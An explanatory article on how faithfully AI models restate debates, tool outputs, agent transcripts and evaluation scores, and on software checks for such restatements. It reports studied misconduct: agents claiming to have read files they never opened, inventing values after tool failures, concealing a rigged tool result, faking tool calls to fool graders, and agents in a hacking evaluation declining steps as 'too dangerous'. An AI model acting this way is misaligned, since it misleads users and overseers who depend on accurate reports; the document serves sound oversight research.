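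The experiments by Kenton and colleagues show why such labels matter. When they weakened the judge by turning off its hidden reasoning and limiting it to short answers, the critic routinely made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem, and the judge was easily swayed. A search for the exact words would have exposed the invented quotations, but not the false claims about misreading.

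### The judge's written reasons

Someone who summarises a debate can use both the transcript and the judge's explanation of the verdict. None of these experiments measured how faithfully a summary reports either one, so a summary could make the mistakes described above, but we don't know how often it would. The closest evidence is about the judges' explanations.

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested five pairs of models on programming problems and visual puzzles. The stronger model in each pair proposed an answer and, in debates, also acted as a critic that could agree or disagree. The weaker model judged whether the answer was correct. Claude Opus then read a selection of the judges' explanations and noted whether each judge had done its own checking, such as tracing the code on an example.

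The last two columns of the table show how often it had, among correct verdicts. The gain is the improvement over consultancy, on a score that weights correct and incorrect answers equally.

| Debater and judge | Gain from debate | Judge checked, consultancy | Judge checked, debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and Qwen3.5-35B | 14.0 points | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash | 14.0 points | 88% | 91% |
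| Claude Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.5 | 15.7 points | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B and gpt-oss-20B | None | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B | None | 67% | 53% |

The first gain fell to 7.3 points with a simpler prompt. No person checked Claude's labels, so the exact percentages are uncertain, but the drop from 82% to 31% is hard to dismiss. Once a critic had spoken, the gpt-oss judge mostly repeated what the debaters had said. Its verdicts in the last column were all correct, but the summary "the judge checked the code and found it correct" would have been false for more than two thirds of them.

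A judge can also report a check that it never ran. In one programming problem, the correct output for the input 0 was 1, but the proposed program printed 4. The critic pointed this out. The gpt-oss judge replied with a table of test cases, including a row in which the program printed 1 for this input because of a special rule for 0, but the program had no such rule. The judge accepted the program with 99% confidence, and a faithful summary of its table would have included the made-up test result.

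Stronger judges did this too. In another debate, both debaters correctly said that a program worked, but the Qwen3.5-35B judge overruled them, claiming the program had a bug. The line above the supposed error prevented that bug. The judge supported its decision with two contradictory traces of the same example. The program's real output matched neither, so running the program once would have exposed the mistake.

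## Do summaries of evaluations and tool results keep what was measured?

Running a program establishes its output, but users usually learn that output from the model that ran it. Many models now work as agents, using tools over many steps and then writing a final report. The *transcript* records every step, including each tool call and its result. According to Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts*, a single transcript can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens, so most people read only the report.

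### Reviews of unopened files

*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) compares agents' reports with their transcripts. The researchers asked agents built on twelve models to review sets of 100 to 519 files. One task was to decide whether a payments service was ready for release, and another was to vet 240 mathematical proofs. Each set was small enough to fit in the context window of any of the eight proprietary models.

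A program worked out from the transcript which files each agent had read. The test was lenient: a file counted if the agent had seen even one line that appeared in no other file. Even so, agents left at least one required file unread in 774 of 1,140 runs (67.9%). Claude Opus 4.8 then compared the reports from these 774 runs with the list of unread files and sorted them into three groups:

| What the report did | Share of incomplete reviews | Example |
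|---|---|---|
| Claimed a complete review | 52.8% | Claude Sonnet 5 opened 1 of the 240 proofs and wrote that it had read them all "in full" |
| Left the gap unmentioned | 27.5% | GPT-5.6-terra wrote that it had "enumerated and compiled all 221 modules", but it had never opened 85 of them |
| Admitted the gap | 19.6% | Claude Opus 5 wrote that it had read 74 of the 240 proofs line by line, and described what it had left out |

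Smyth and colleagues call the first two groups misleading. Together, these groups made up 80.4% of the incomplete reviews, from 59% for Claude Opus 5 to 96% for GPT-5.6-luna. The GPT-5.6-terra example shows why the second group is misleading. Every number in its statement is true, but a reader would assume that the agent had read what it compiled.

The researchers had also planted defects in the files. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58% of them, while agents that had opened every file missed 32%. Agents that admitted a gap missed more (77%), but their users knew that the review was incomplete.

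In a separate experiment with six of the models, requiring the agent to share the work with subagents reduced the number of incomplete reviews from 342 to 195 out of 600. Among the reviews still incomplete, the share with misleading reports rose from 81% to 94%. The total number of misleading reports still fell from about 276 to 183, but only because the agents read more files, and they were no more honest about the files they skipped.

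Smyth and colleagues made the file sets large and scattered the evidence across them, partly because simpler sets did not reliably produce the behaviour, so the 67.9% can't be taken as a rate for agents' work in general. The classification also depends on one model's reading of the reports. Claude gave the same classification all eight times for 91% of the incomplete runs, which shows consistency but not accuracy. In the clearest cases, though, anyone can check the report without a judge, by comparing "all 240" with a transcript in which the agent opened one file.

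A model that has read a file can still misreport it. When the researchers gave a model only a single defective proof to approve, in some runs it silently corrected the wrong step while restating it, then certified the proof. GPT-6 Astra also silently corrected a wrong factorisation when translating it into Lean.

### When a tool returns nothing usable

Suppose a user asks for a bank balance and the tool returns the status "ok" with the value "#Zx!!". An honest agent would say that the account service returned an unreadable value. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Sethi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026) classify two kinds of answer as dishonest. In the first, the agent states a balance, either by inventing one or by presenting "#Zx!!" as the balance. In the second, it gives a false excuse, such as "I am not able to access account balances", when the tool exists for that purpose.

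In a test on 688 requests for which the tool never returned a usable value, Gemini 2.5 Flash, now an old model, gave dishonest answers 14.1% of the time with an ordinary system prompt. Across all the prompts tested, including those of three widely used agent frameworks, the rate ranged from 10% to 25%.

How often the model was dishonest depended almost entirely on whether the tool reported an error. The model was never dishonest under the ordinary prompt when the tool returned an error status, but it was dishonest 45% of the time when the tool returned "ok" with the value blacked out.

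Dishonest answers fell from 14.1% to 0.87% when an added instruction told the model to begin its answer with a line stating whether retrieval was "OK" or "FAILED", and listed what counts as a failure. With instructions that only told the model to check the tool's output, the rate was 4.5% to 6.5%. Sethi and colleagues conclude that the model needs an explicitly named alternative to answering. The same instruction worked less well in the three agent frameworks, where it removed between half and four fifths of the dishonest answers.

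A program can easily read the status line, but the line covers only the retrieval. Some answers had a correct "FAILED" line followed by a false explanation. Every tool result in the experiment was unusable, so the experiment could not measure how often the instruction would make a model reject a good value.

A broader remedy is to have the agent check its report against its own record. In *MCAIR*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe to detect from an agent's activations when it was likely to claim more than it had done. When the probe detected this, the system prompted the agent to review its evidence and correct its report. This reduced overstated reports by 40.6% on average in three small open models.

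### The right number in the wrong file

An agent can also run a tool correctly, obtain the right value and still answer with a different one. Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Same Simulation, Different Evidence* using PHREEQC, a program that simulates water chemistry. Agents had to set up and run a simulation, then choose one of four answers.

PHREEQC writes its results to a report. An agent can also define a second output file, which gives the same results with more digits. In one run, the report gave a pH of 2.751 and the agent's file gave 2.75065. GPT-5.1 read only its own file, cut off the last two digits instead of rounding, and chose 2.750 over the correct answer, 2.751.

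PHREEQC always gives the same output for the same input, so Zhang and colleagues could rerun all 11,007 of the agents' simulations. For each question with a numerical answer, they could then check separately whether the agent had computed the right value, seen it, and answered with it. When the report came as a file instead of directly in the tool's response, three GPT models didn't open it in 42% to 60% of runs. These models still computed the right value about as often, but answered with it less often.

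To isolate the effect, the researchers stopped GPT-5.2 after a successful simulation and continued from that point in two ways. The model answered 71.2% of questions correctly when the report appeared in the response and 61.8% when the model had to open the file. The simulations were identical, so the entire loss of 9.4 percentage points occurred after the computation.

Instructing these models to round correctly did not help, so poor rounding may not be the explanation. GPT-5.2 still chose the truncated value in 17 of the 25 cases where truncating and rounding gave different options. Telling the agents to take the value from the official report worked much better. With that instruction, agents that saw the right value answered with it about 99% of the time.

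These models are old, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely made the mistake. An error of 0.001 in a pH would seldom matter outside a multiple-choice test. The experiment still shows that an agent can misreport a result even when the tool works correctly, if a second version of the result is easier to reach.

### The case of 491 and 492

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe a stranger case from Anthropic's pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Automated tests had shown that the model sometimes ignored a tool's output when that output was wrong or surprising. In one test, the user asked the model to solve a simple arithmetic problem with a code tool. The correct answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The system prompt said that tool outputs were hidden from the user for security reasons, but it also told the model to report results accurately. The model answered 491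 and did not mention that the tool had returned 492.

The model gave the correct answer but misrepresented what the tool had returned. The user had asked for the tool's result, so replying only "491" implied that the tool had produced that number. A faithful reply would have been, "The tool returned 492, but I get 491 when I work it out myself, so the tool may be faulty." The user would then have known not to trust the tool with a harder problem that the model could not solve without it.

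To explain this, the researchers used a natural language autoencoder to describe what was happening inside the model. The descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before it called the tool. They checked this with an *attribution graph*, which estimates how much each feature contributes to a particular output. A feature for "ends in 91" was already active while the model read the problem. The final answer drew on the tool's 492, but more strongly on the model's own earlier result.

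The descriptions also mentioned deception, but only at the token where the model gave its answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take this to mean that the model registered the conflict, not that it had planned to deceive. This reading is reasonable, but it rests on a single transcript and on descriptions that often contain false details.

Comparing the answer with the tool's output would have revealed the problem, but comparing it with the correct solution would not. Huang and Deng recommend printing a solver's verdict automatically, but their method assumes that the verdict is right. Printing the tool's output here would not have helped, because the user would have read 492, which the researchers had deliberately made wrong.

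Models more often make the opposite mistake and pass on a tool's error. In *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools*, Yang, Song and colleagues (2026) altered the results of web searches, subagents and a code tool for 14 models. When they changed the code tool's numbers by a factor of up to two, the models gave the wrong number as their answer in 35.5% of cases on average. When search results contained plausible false answers, the models gave those answers in 68% of cases on average. Among the search and code answers that repeated an altered result, only 4.2% warned the user of a conflict.

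Full reasoning is available for two Qwen models. In the runs where they passed on a wrong number from the code tool, their reasoning mentioned a conflict 88% of the time for one model and 96% for the other. In most of those runs, the reasoning also contained the correct value.

These answers accurately repeated the tool's wrong output, while Claude gave the true answer without showing what the tool had returned. In both cases, the user needed to see the two values and learn that they differed. In six of the models, an instruction to investigate such conflicts with further tool calls reduced the share of wrong numbers passed on from the code tool from 40% to 30%.

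### From transcript to score to sentence

A formal evaluation adds more steps between what an agent did and what people read about it:

1. The software records a transcript of each run.
2. A grader decides whether the agent succeeded. It may compare the agent's answer with a stored one, run tests on its code, or ask a language model to judge the work.
3. A script counts the successes and divides by the number of runs.
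4. A dashboard shows the resulting score, usually as a bar or a point on a line.
5. A person or a language model describes the chart in words.

The arithmetic in the third step is the only part anyone can check beyond doubt. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) recommends saving the grader's input, marking rules and decision along with the transcript. Without these records, nobody can find out why the grader accepted a disputed success.

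Even the transcript may not be a reliable record. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during an evaluation. Smyth and colleagues cite an investigation in which METR, an independent evaluator, found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts. The agents were testing ways to tamper with their transcripts, which they expected the grader to inspect.

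### Twelve successes in fifty runs

Suppose an agent attempts a hacking task 50 times and succeeds in 12 runs. The script reports a score of 24%. Another 50 runs would probably give a slightly different score, so a careful report includes a *confidence interval*, a range of underlying success rates that fit the result.

The *Wilson interval*, which Smyth and colleagues also use, contains every rate p for which the observed score would not be surprising. At the usual 95% level, this means that the score lies within 1.96 standard errors of p:

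|0.24 − p| ≤ 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/50)

Solving for p gives a range from 14.3% to 37.4%. At the lower end, where p = 0.143, the standard error is √(0.143 × 0.857/50) = 0.0495. Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.097, which matches the distance from 0.143 to 0.24.

A faithful summary would be, "With this prompt and these tools, the agent succeeded in 12 of 50 single attempts (24%, 95% interval 14% to 37%)." A program could fill in the numbers. The shorter summary "The model usually fails" is accurate for these runs, and even the top of the interval is well below 50%. But it omits the test conditions, the success rate and the uncertainty, which a reader might need.

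Without the interval, the reader cannot tell a score of 24% from one of 2%, or a test with 50 runs from one with 5. Someone deciding whether to restrict access to the model might respond very differently to a success rate of 37% than to one of 14%.

A summary that leaves out the prompt and the rest of the set-up makes the result sound like a fixed property of the model. *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* points out that a success rate alone doesn't show how much better the agent could do with more work to adapt it to the task. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found that raising limits on computing power changed both the measured ability of agents and the apparent speed of progress.

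The number of attempts can reverse the practical conclusion. If each attempt has an independent 24% chance of success, the chance of at least one success in five attempts is 1 − 0.76⁵, or about 75%. At the ends of the interval, it is 54% and 90%. An attacker who can try five times usually succeeds, even though "the model usually fails" is true of a single attempt.

This calculation assumes that all 50 runs were attempts at the same task. If they were single attempts at 50 different tasks, the agent might always solve 12 of them and never solve the other 38. With five attempts at each task, it would then still solve only 24% of them. The score is the same in both cases, so a summary has to state how many tasks there were and how many times the agent tried each one.

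Comparisons between models lose information in the same way. Suppose a second agent succeeds in 18 of 50 runs, or 36%, compared with 24% for the first. The dashboard shows one bar 50% taller than the other, and the summary reads, "The new model is 50% better." Both omit that if the two agents were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap of at least 12 percentage points about one time in five.

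### Wrong score or wrong summary?

The confidence interval covers only chance differences between runs, so it would be just as narrow if the grader had made the same mistake every time.

Suppose that in 3 of the 12 runs graded as successful, the agent found the answer online instead of breaking into the target. The score should then be 9/50, or 18%, so the sentence "The agent succeeded in 12 of 50 runs" accurately restates a wrong score. If the grader was right about all 12, the score is correct, but a summary that says "The agent can break into a quarter of company networks" is still wrong.

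Comparing the summary with the score shows whether the summary misreports the score, but someone has to go back to the transcripts to find out whether the score itself is wrong. The two errors also have to be fixed separately, one by correcting the summary and the other by improving the grader.

Errors in scoring are common. In July 2026, AISI reported finding cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber capabilities. The test questions can also be faulty. Zhang and colleagues started with 200 questions and discarded 42 after rerunning the simulations. Nine lacked units, 17 had answers that changed with the simulator's numerical settings, and one had the wrong answer marked as correct. Scores rose without the faulty questions, because they had often penalised models unfairly.

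A judge can also lack the information it needs. In the study of failed tools, some users asked for information that the tool was never designed to provide. A model that refused for this reason was being honest, but the judge often labelled the refusal a false excuse. A person checked ten such labels and found all ten wrong, so Sethi and colleagues excluded these requests from their main results.

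### Tools that summarise transcripts

Checking scores against transcripts takes a lot of reading. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged it infeasible to read every transcript by hand, so it used language models to search for cheating. Several tools now help with this, including Transluce's Docent, which looks for broken tasks and unexpected behaviour. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Scout*, built with AISI, runs *scanners* over thousands of transcripts. Each scanner is either a search for certain words or a language model given instructions on what to find.

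Dubois, Zorer and colleagues (2026), in *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems*, show how scanning transcripts can change the interpretation of a score. They ran agents on 40 hacking challenges, ten times each, and the scores were unexpectedly low. When they read some of the transcripts, they found that some agents had declined to take key steps, often calling them "too dangerous". A search for words such as "dangerous" and "sorry" missed many of these refusals, so they had a language model sort the transcripts into four categories, from no refusal to persistent refusal. The low score was a correct count of successes, but "the model lacks the skill" would have been a poor summary because in some runs the model had not really tried.

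A scanner's output is also a restatement, and it can be wrong. Dubois and colleagues report that scanners sometimes continue the agent's task instead of grading it, and sometimes describe content that is not in the transcript. They recommend making the scanner cite the relevant lines, and comparing its labels with those of human readers, again each time the scanner's model changes.

Even a fairly accurate scanner can give a misleading total. Suppose agents cheated in 20 of 1,000 runs, and a scanner catches 18 of these but also wrongly flags 49 (5%) of the other 980. It flags 67 runs in all, so a dashboard that reports "cheating in 6.7% of runs" would give more than three times the true rate of 2%. To keep the scanner's mistakes out of the summary, someone has to review the flagged runs or correct the total.

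Citations let a person quickly confirm that a reported event took place, but a report that "The scanner found no cheating" has no event to cite. Dubois and colleagues therefore advise people to read some of the transcripts that the scanner did not flag. If 5% of the unflagged transcripts contained cheating, a random sample of 60 would miss all of them about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046). So a clean sample of 60 is good evidence that the rate of missed cheating is below about 5%, but it does not show that the rate is zero.

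Newer tools put more emphasis on linking summaries to their sources. AISI's Transect, released in October 2026, lets evaluators check their interpretation of a run against its transcript. *From Scores to Process Evidence*, a 2026 ICML keynote, presents a system that turns long runs into short narratives with links to the evidence. Such links make errors easier to find only if someone follows them.

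### From research summaries to safety reports

The final step, turning results into prose, resembles a task that Peters and Chin-Yee gave to ten language models, which was to summarize research. The models' summaries broadened the conclusions far more often than experts' summaries did, and the newer models tended to do worse than the older ones. The researchers suggest testing models for this error and lowering their *temperature*, a setting that controls how random a model's output is.

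Repeating the test with current models would show whether the problem remains, as Zyskind's 2026 experiment suggests it does.

Summaries of evaluations can also easily overstate what was measured. "The agent solved 12 of 50 tasks" can become "the agent solves some tasks" and then "AI agents can do this work". The first change turns a past result into a general ability, and the second extends that ability from one agent to AI agents in general.

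AI developers publish evaluation results in safety reports called *system cards*, and some acknowledge there that their models misreport. Smyth and colleagues cite Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, where the company admits that the model can pass on subagents' claims to users without checking them. In its card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI lists "overclaiming success" among the model's misaligned behaviours when it writes code.

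These weaknesses would matter if developers used such models to draft safety reports, but we don't know how much. Smyth and colleagues measured how agents describe their own work, and Peters and Chin-Yee measured summaries of published research. Neither study tested how often a model-written paragraph in a safety report misstates the evaluation it describes.

The number of summarising steps would also matter. One model might summarise each transcript, a second might combine those summaries, and a third might write the paragraph for the report. If each kept a given condition 90% of the time, independently of the others, the condition would reach the reader about 73% of the time.

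## Which parts of a restatement can be checked without another language model?

An ordinary program can catch some of these losses. It gives the same result every time, and persuasive wording has no effect on it. But it can only compare what someone has defined exactly, so how much of a text it covers depends heavily on the method.

Suppose a verification tool examines a sorting function to find out whether its output is always in order. The tool reports: "The property holds for all inputs up to length 64, assuming no overflow." (An overflow occurs when a calculation produces a number too large for the computer to store.) It also saves a record:

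| Field | Value |
|---|---|
| result | holds |
| max_length | 64 |
| assumption | no overflow |
| integer_bits | 64 |

The last field means that the computer stores each number in 64 bits, which has nothing to do with the length of the list.

### Matching quotations

The strictest check is to search the source for a quotation's exact words, as Khan and colleagues did in their debates about science-fiction stories. This takes very little computation and is especially useful for catching wrong citations, which language models often miss. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested ten models, all now superseded, by moving legal citations to a different page of the same court case. The models caught only 37% to 61% of the changes, because the wrong page usually concerned the same dispute. Most of the passages contained word-for-word quotations, so a text search of the cited page should expose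 most of the changes.

An exact quotation can still mislead. "The property holds for all inputs" is quoted word for word from the tool's report but leaves out both conditions. Requiring quotations to include the whole sentence would prevent this, but in a longer document a condition may be several pages away from the claim it limits.

Real quotations often differ from the source in small ways, so many checkers relax the rule. The one in *Verifiable by Construction* (2026), which concerns quotations from clinical guidelines, ignores differences in capitals and spacing. It also accepts an ellipsis if the fragments on either side appear in the source in the same order, so "The property holds for all inputs … assuming no overflow" passes even though it omits the length limit. The checker also ignores fragments shorter than ten characters, so it would accept "The property holds for all inputs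 … any size … assuming no overflow", although "any size" does not appear in the report.

*GRACE* (2026), which presents a set of questions about Canadian law, uses a similar rule because the model Nemotron often joined the opening of a provision to one of its subparagraphs and left out the text between them. This can be a legitimate way to quote a statute, but an exact search would treat the quotation as invented. A text search can't determine whether the missing words matter, because that is a legal question.

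Searching for a fragment of the output can even reverse a result. *Untrusted Authors, Trusted Answers* (Kirsch, 2026) describes a program that searched a proof checker's output for "VERIFIED". The checker reported failures as "NOT VERIFIED", which contains that word, so the program counted every check as a success. The mistake was discovered when a deliberately invalid proof passed. Kirsch corrected the program to compare the exact status line and recommends testing any such program on a proof that should fail.

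### Inserting and confirming numbers

Text matching works poorly for numbers. By design, the test in *Verbatim Data Transcription Failures in LLM Code Generation* (2026) rejects a correct value written in scientific notation, because the digits no longer match. It would also find "64" inside "640".

One solution is to have a program insert the numbers instead of the model. In *Towards Verifiable Text Generation with Symbolic References*, Torroba Hennigen, Shen and colleagues (2023) had models write the name of a data field wherever a value belonged. For the sorting function, a model would write "up to length [max_length]", and the program would insert 64.

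In summaries of basketball games, the models chose the right field 99.5% to 99.8% of the time. Searching the data afterwards for a matching value found the right field only 35% to 46% of the time, because many statistics in a game have the same value. The field names let readers see where each number came from. In a test with 60 people, this made checking 20% faster, but readers were no more likely to find the errors. The model still writes the words around each number, so a sentence can be false even if its number is correct. For example, "The property holds for all inputs longer than [max_length]" would print the correct value, 64, but the claim would be false.

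Another solution is to let the model write the number and have a program confirm it. Solatorio (2025), in *Proof-Carrying Numbers (PCN)*, proposes the following procedure:

1. A database supplies a set of claims. Each has an identifier, a value, a unit and a description of what the value measures.
2. The model attaches a claim's identifier to each number it writes.
3. The display software looks up the claim and compares the two values under a stated rule.
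4. If they match, the software marks the number as verified. All other numbers remain unverified.

Solatorio proves that a number can get the "verified" mark only by matching a claim. A model can't fake the mark by writing "verified" in its text, because the display software controls the mark. Each number needs only one lookup, so checking takes far less time than generating the text. But a correct number without an identifier remains unverified, so the method is useful only if the model adds identifiers reliably.

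The comparison rule also has to suit the number. Solatorio allows exact equality, rounding, or a tolerance for numbers with a word such as "about". With a tolerance of 10%, "about 70" would pass for the sorting function, because the permitted range extends to 70.4. But nobody has checked lists of 65 to 70 numbers, so an upper limit like this one needs exact equality. The rounding rule can also accept a wrong number, because it rounds both values before comparing them. If a country's economy grew by 5.7%, rounding to whole numbers correctly allows "6%", but it also allows "6.4%".

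### Where the number came from

A restated number can appear in the source files but be attributed to the wrong result. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) hand-labelled 256 numerical claims from papers written by AI research agents. About four in five of the unsupported numbers did appear in the agent's files, but belonged to a different experiment, metric or run. A program that only checked whether a number appeared anywhere in the files accepted 87% to 95% of these misattributed numbers.

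A restatement of the sorting function's record could make the same mistake. "The property holds for all 64-bit inputs" contains a number from the record, but 64 is the number of bits, and the sentence omits the limit on length.

Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a stricter checker that uses no language model. It tests whether the words around a number identify a particular result in the files, and compares the match with those for nearby decoy numbers. People agreed with 78 of the 85 claims it certified (92%), but this strictness limited its coverage to 23% of the claims. Most of the others could also be traced to the right source, so a failed check is a reason for a person to look, but very weak evidence that the number is wrong. A language model given the same evidence confirmed more of the correct claims but accepted about three times as many misattributed ones.

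The search is unnecessary if the agent has to identify the source of each number as it writes. *Vibe-Trading* (2026) describes a financial system that checks each number against the tool call, field or run that the agent cites. The system doesn't accept the same value from another run. It also doesn't accept a file that the agent wrote or edited, since the agent could otherwise create its own evidence. The check doesn't guarantee that every unit or financial interpretation is right.

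### When the numbers are true but the selection misleads

A report can mislead by leaving out results, even if every number in it is correctly attributed. *Provenance Before Prose* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from brain imaging. In a comparison of people with obesity and people of normal weight, 10,041 connections between brain regions differed between the groups. When the analysis also accounted for body mass index (BMI), only 8 remained. The groups had been defined by BMI, so a report that gives only the first number wrongly suggests that the label "obese" has an effect beyond that of BMI. Every check described so far would accept that report.

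The remedy is to define each claim as a unit before the model writes anything. A program builds a list of permitted claims, each with its source, its numbers, the direction of the effect and a limit on how strong the wording can be. In the brain-imaging example, 10,041 and 8 belong to one claim, and the rules forbid phrases such as "independent obesity effect". A second program prints the claims, and the model writes only the sentences that connect them. For the sorting function, the result, the length limit and the assumption would form one claim, so they would always appear together.

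Fan and colleagues also tested this on clinical trials, where reviewers checked whether reports preserved the direction of each effect. When the model chose what went into a fixed template, 14.3% of the reports that stated a clear direction had it backwards, compared with none when the claims were locked. The data already recorded the right direction, so the locked system only had to reproduce it.

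In the brain-imaging test, locking the claims also cut a DeepSeek model's median time per report from 112 seconds to 77. The greater effort comes earlier, when someone has to define the claims and wording rules for each subject. The connecting sentences also remain a risk, since reports with locked claims still averaged 0.75 strongly worded sentences with no hedge, compared with 2.95 in freely written reports.

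### Sentences with one fixed meaning

A *controlled natural language* goes further by fixing the wording too. It is a restricted form of a language such as English, with a grammar that lists the permitted sentences and gives each one exactly one meaning. For the sorting function, the grammar might contain a single pattern:

"The property holds for all inputs up to length [number], assuming [condition]."

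A program can write this sentence from the record, and a second program can turn the sentence back into the result, the limit and the assumption. "The property holds for all inputs" doesn't fit the grammar, so the second program rejects it. But if the grammar's author adds a pattern without a condition, a model can choose that one instead.

The main limitation is that the grammar can express only what its author planned for. It has no sentence for explaining why the result matters or whether 64 items are enough for a particular user. Readers may also interpret a permitted sentence differently from its formal definition, which no parser can detect.

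Boggust, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Semantic Regexes*, applied a similar idea to descriptions of the features in a model's activations. Their language has three basic parts:

- A *symbol* matches exact text, so `[:symbol color:]` matches only "color".
- A *lexeme* matches the forms of a word, such as "colors" and "coloring".
- A *field* matches a category, so `[:field color:]` matches "red" and "blue".

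A description can join these parts in sequence, make one optional or limit it to a context such as politics. One model used 17 words to describe a feature that responds to "54" in dates, times and other references, while the semantic regex for the same feature is `[:symbol 54:]`.

In tests on GPT-2 and Gemma-2, semantic regexes were about as accurate as ordinary descriptions. Their median length was 41 characters, compared with 139 and 55 for two methods that used ordinary English. But only the symbols can be checked with a simple text match. Deciding whether a word belongs to a field, or whether a passage is about politics, takes judgement, and Boggust and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to score the descriptions. The language also covers only patterns in text, so it could describe a feature that fires on "64" as `[:symbol 64:]` but cannot express the verdict on the sorting function.

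### Does the verdict imply the sentence?

If a restatement is written in logical form, a solver can test whether it claims more than the verdict. The verdict on the sorting function becomes "For every list, if its length is at most 64 and no overflow occurs, the output is in order." The solver looks for a situation where the verdict is true but the restatement is false. If none exists, the verdict implies the restatement.

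| Restatement | Implied? | Situation the solver could find |
|---|---|---|
| The property holds up to length 32, assuming no overflow | Yes | None |
| The property holds up to length 64 | No | A list of 10 numbers causes an overflow and comes out in the wrong order |
| The property holds for all inputs, assuming no overflow | No | A list of 65 numbers comes out in the wrong order |
| The property holds for at least one input | No | Every list causes an overflow and comes out in the wrong order |

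The last row is easy to get wrong. If every list caused an overflow, the verdict would still be true, but we couldn't conclude anything from it about any actual list.

The test detects restatements that claim too much, but a restatement can pass by claiming very little. To find such losses, the solver can run the test in reverse, checking whether the restatement implies the verdict. The first row fails this reverse test because it omits half the range that the tool checked.

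The solver compares formulas, so the restatement must first be translated into one. An ordinary program can translate a controlled language, but free prose usually requires a language model, which may correct an error in the sentence while translating it. Suppose the restatement is "The property holds up to length 64" and the model adds "assuming no overflow" to the formula because the verdict contains those words. The solver would correctly approve the formula, but the reader would still see the sentence without the condition.

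Giving the model a smaller task reduces this risk. The system in *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026) turns written rules about who may access what into formal policies. The model only fills in a fixed form for each sentence. An ordinary compiler turns the forms into formal rules and links each rule to its sentence. Five automatic checks look for signs of misreading, and a language model translates each rule back into English. A person reviews the flagged rules before the policy takes effect.

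Kekatos and colleagues propose a similar test for fact-checking, where the evidence should logically imply the published justification. None of the 121 works they reviewed formally specified how to write a claim in a form that software can check.

### Checking each translation

Compilers present a similar problem, because an error in translating a program into machine code can change what the program does. One approach is to prove once that the compiler translates every program correctly. Another, called *translation validation*, is to check each translation separately. A validator compares the original program with the translation and accepts it only if it can establish that the two behave the same way, so a compiler error leads to a rejected translation instead of a faulty program. However, the validator has to run every time, and it may reject a correct translation that it can't analyse.

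The second approach suits language models better, because nobody can prove that a model will always write faithful sentences. Kirsch's July 2026 calculus extends it to chains of translations with different levels of reliability. For example, a question about a C program might pass through machine code and a model of its possible states before reaching a solver. Where a step has the necessary software, the system checks it like this:

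1. Run the original program and record what it does.
2. Translate the program and run the translation.
3. Convert the translation's behaviour back into the terms of the original.
4. Compare the two records step by step, using a declared list of what the translation must preserve.

In one test, a two-instruction program jumped to an address that contained no code. The original stopped there but the translation did not, and the check identified the step and the value that differed.

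Anything missing from the declared list counts as a declared loss. Losses accumulate along a chain, and the guarantee for the whole chain is no stronger than the guarantee for its weakest step. In the C example, the first step is a compiler that has no check of this kind, so the checked part of the chain begins with the machine code.

If the answer is an input that makes the program fail, anyone can check it by running the original program on that input, much as they can check a satisfying assignment. A verdict that no input makes the program fail, like the one on the sorting function, depends on every step being correct.

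The check took little time in Kirsch's example, where translation took about 5 milliseconds and the solver about 50. It also caught 51 of the 55 errors that Kirsch planted in one translator, and a separate set of test questions caught the other 4. Earlier rounds missed some errors because the test inputs were too simple. For instance, many were all zeros, which hid the difference between two operations.

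Like back-translation, the check misses errors that both sides share. The translator and the program that ran the original once both treated a multiplication instruction as an addition, so their results agreed. In a later test, Kirsch planted six such shared errors, and the comparison caught none of them. A separately developed translation caught four, and an outside simulator caught all six. AI models wrote all the code and most of the paper, and no human checked whether either was correct in meaning, so independent checks like these were essential.

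### What ordinary prose lacks

The calculus accepts any language in which every expression has a defined meaning, even notation for chemical molecules. Ordinary prose doesn't meet this requirement, or several others:

| Requirement | Controlled sentence | Ordinary prose |
|---|---|---|
| One defined meaning | The grammar supplies it | "Works for typical inputs" could refer to many different sets of lists |
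| The same interpretation every time | A parser always returns the same result | Two readers may disagree |
| A way back to the terms of the verdict | Each slot corresponds to a field in the record | "Works reliably" corresponds to no field |
| A declared list of what the text preserves | The pattern fixes it | Writers rarely list what they have left out |

The last requirement is the easiest to meet. A program could print the full record next to a model's paragraph, so readers can at least see the conditions.

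### Testing the model that explains

When software can't check an explanation directly, it can still test whether the language model understands what it has to explain. *Automated Testing of LLM-Based Post Hoc Explainers Using Model Checking* (Gross and Spieker, 2026) does this for explanations of a *policy*, a rule that chooses an action in each situation. It uses Storm, a probabilistic model checker, to calculate the exact chance of reaching a goal from every situation.

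Suppose a robot has a 0.8 chance of reaching the exit if it goes right and a 0.9 chance if it goes down. The explanation "It went right because that gave the best chance" is then false.

Gross and Spieker tested three open models in seven small environments, including a river-crossing puzzle and a scheduling task. The models answered questions such as which action was best or whether the goal was still reachable. They replied in a fixed format, so a program could compare their answers with Storm's results. Qwen3.5 scored 85%, Gemma 4 31B scored 70% and Gemma 3 1B scored 43%, compared with 51% for random answers.

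Scores varied widely around the average. Qwen3.5 scored 99% on the river-crossing puzzle but only 59% on the scheduling task, where random answers scored 53%. The researchers had also chosen difficult situations. With randomly chosen situations, the smallest model scored about the same as chance.

The questions were about the best possible actions, and the test didn't grade free-text explanations of what a particular policy had done. A model that fails these questions can't be relied on to explain a policy, and even one that passes may write a false explanation.

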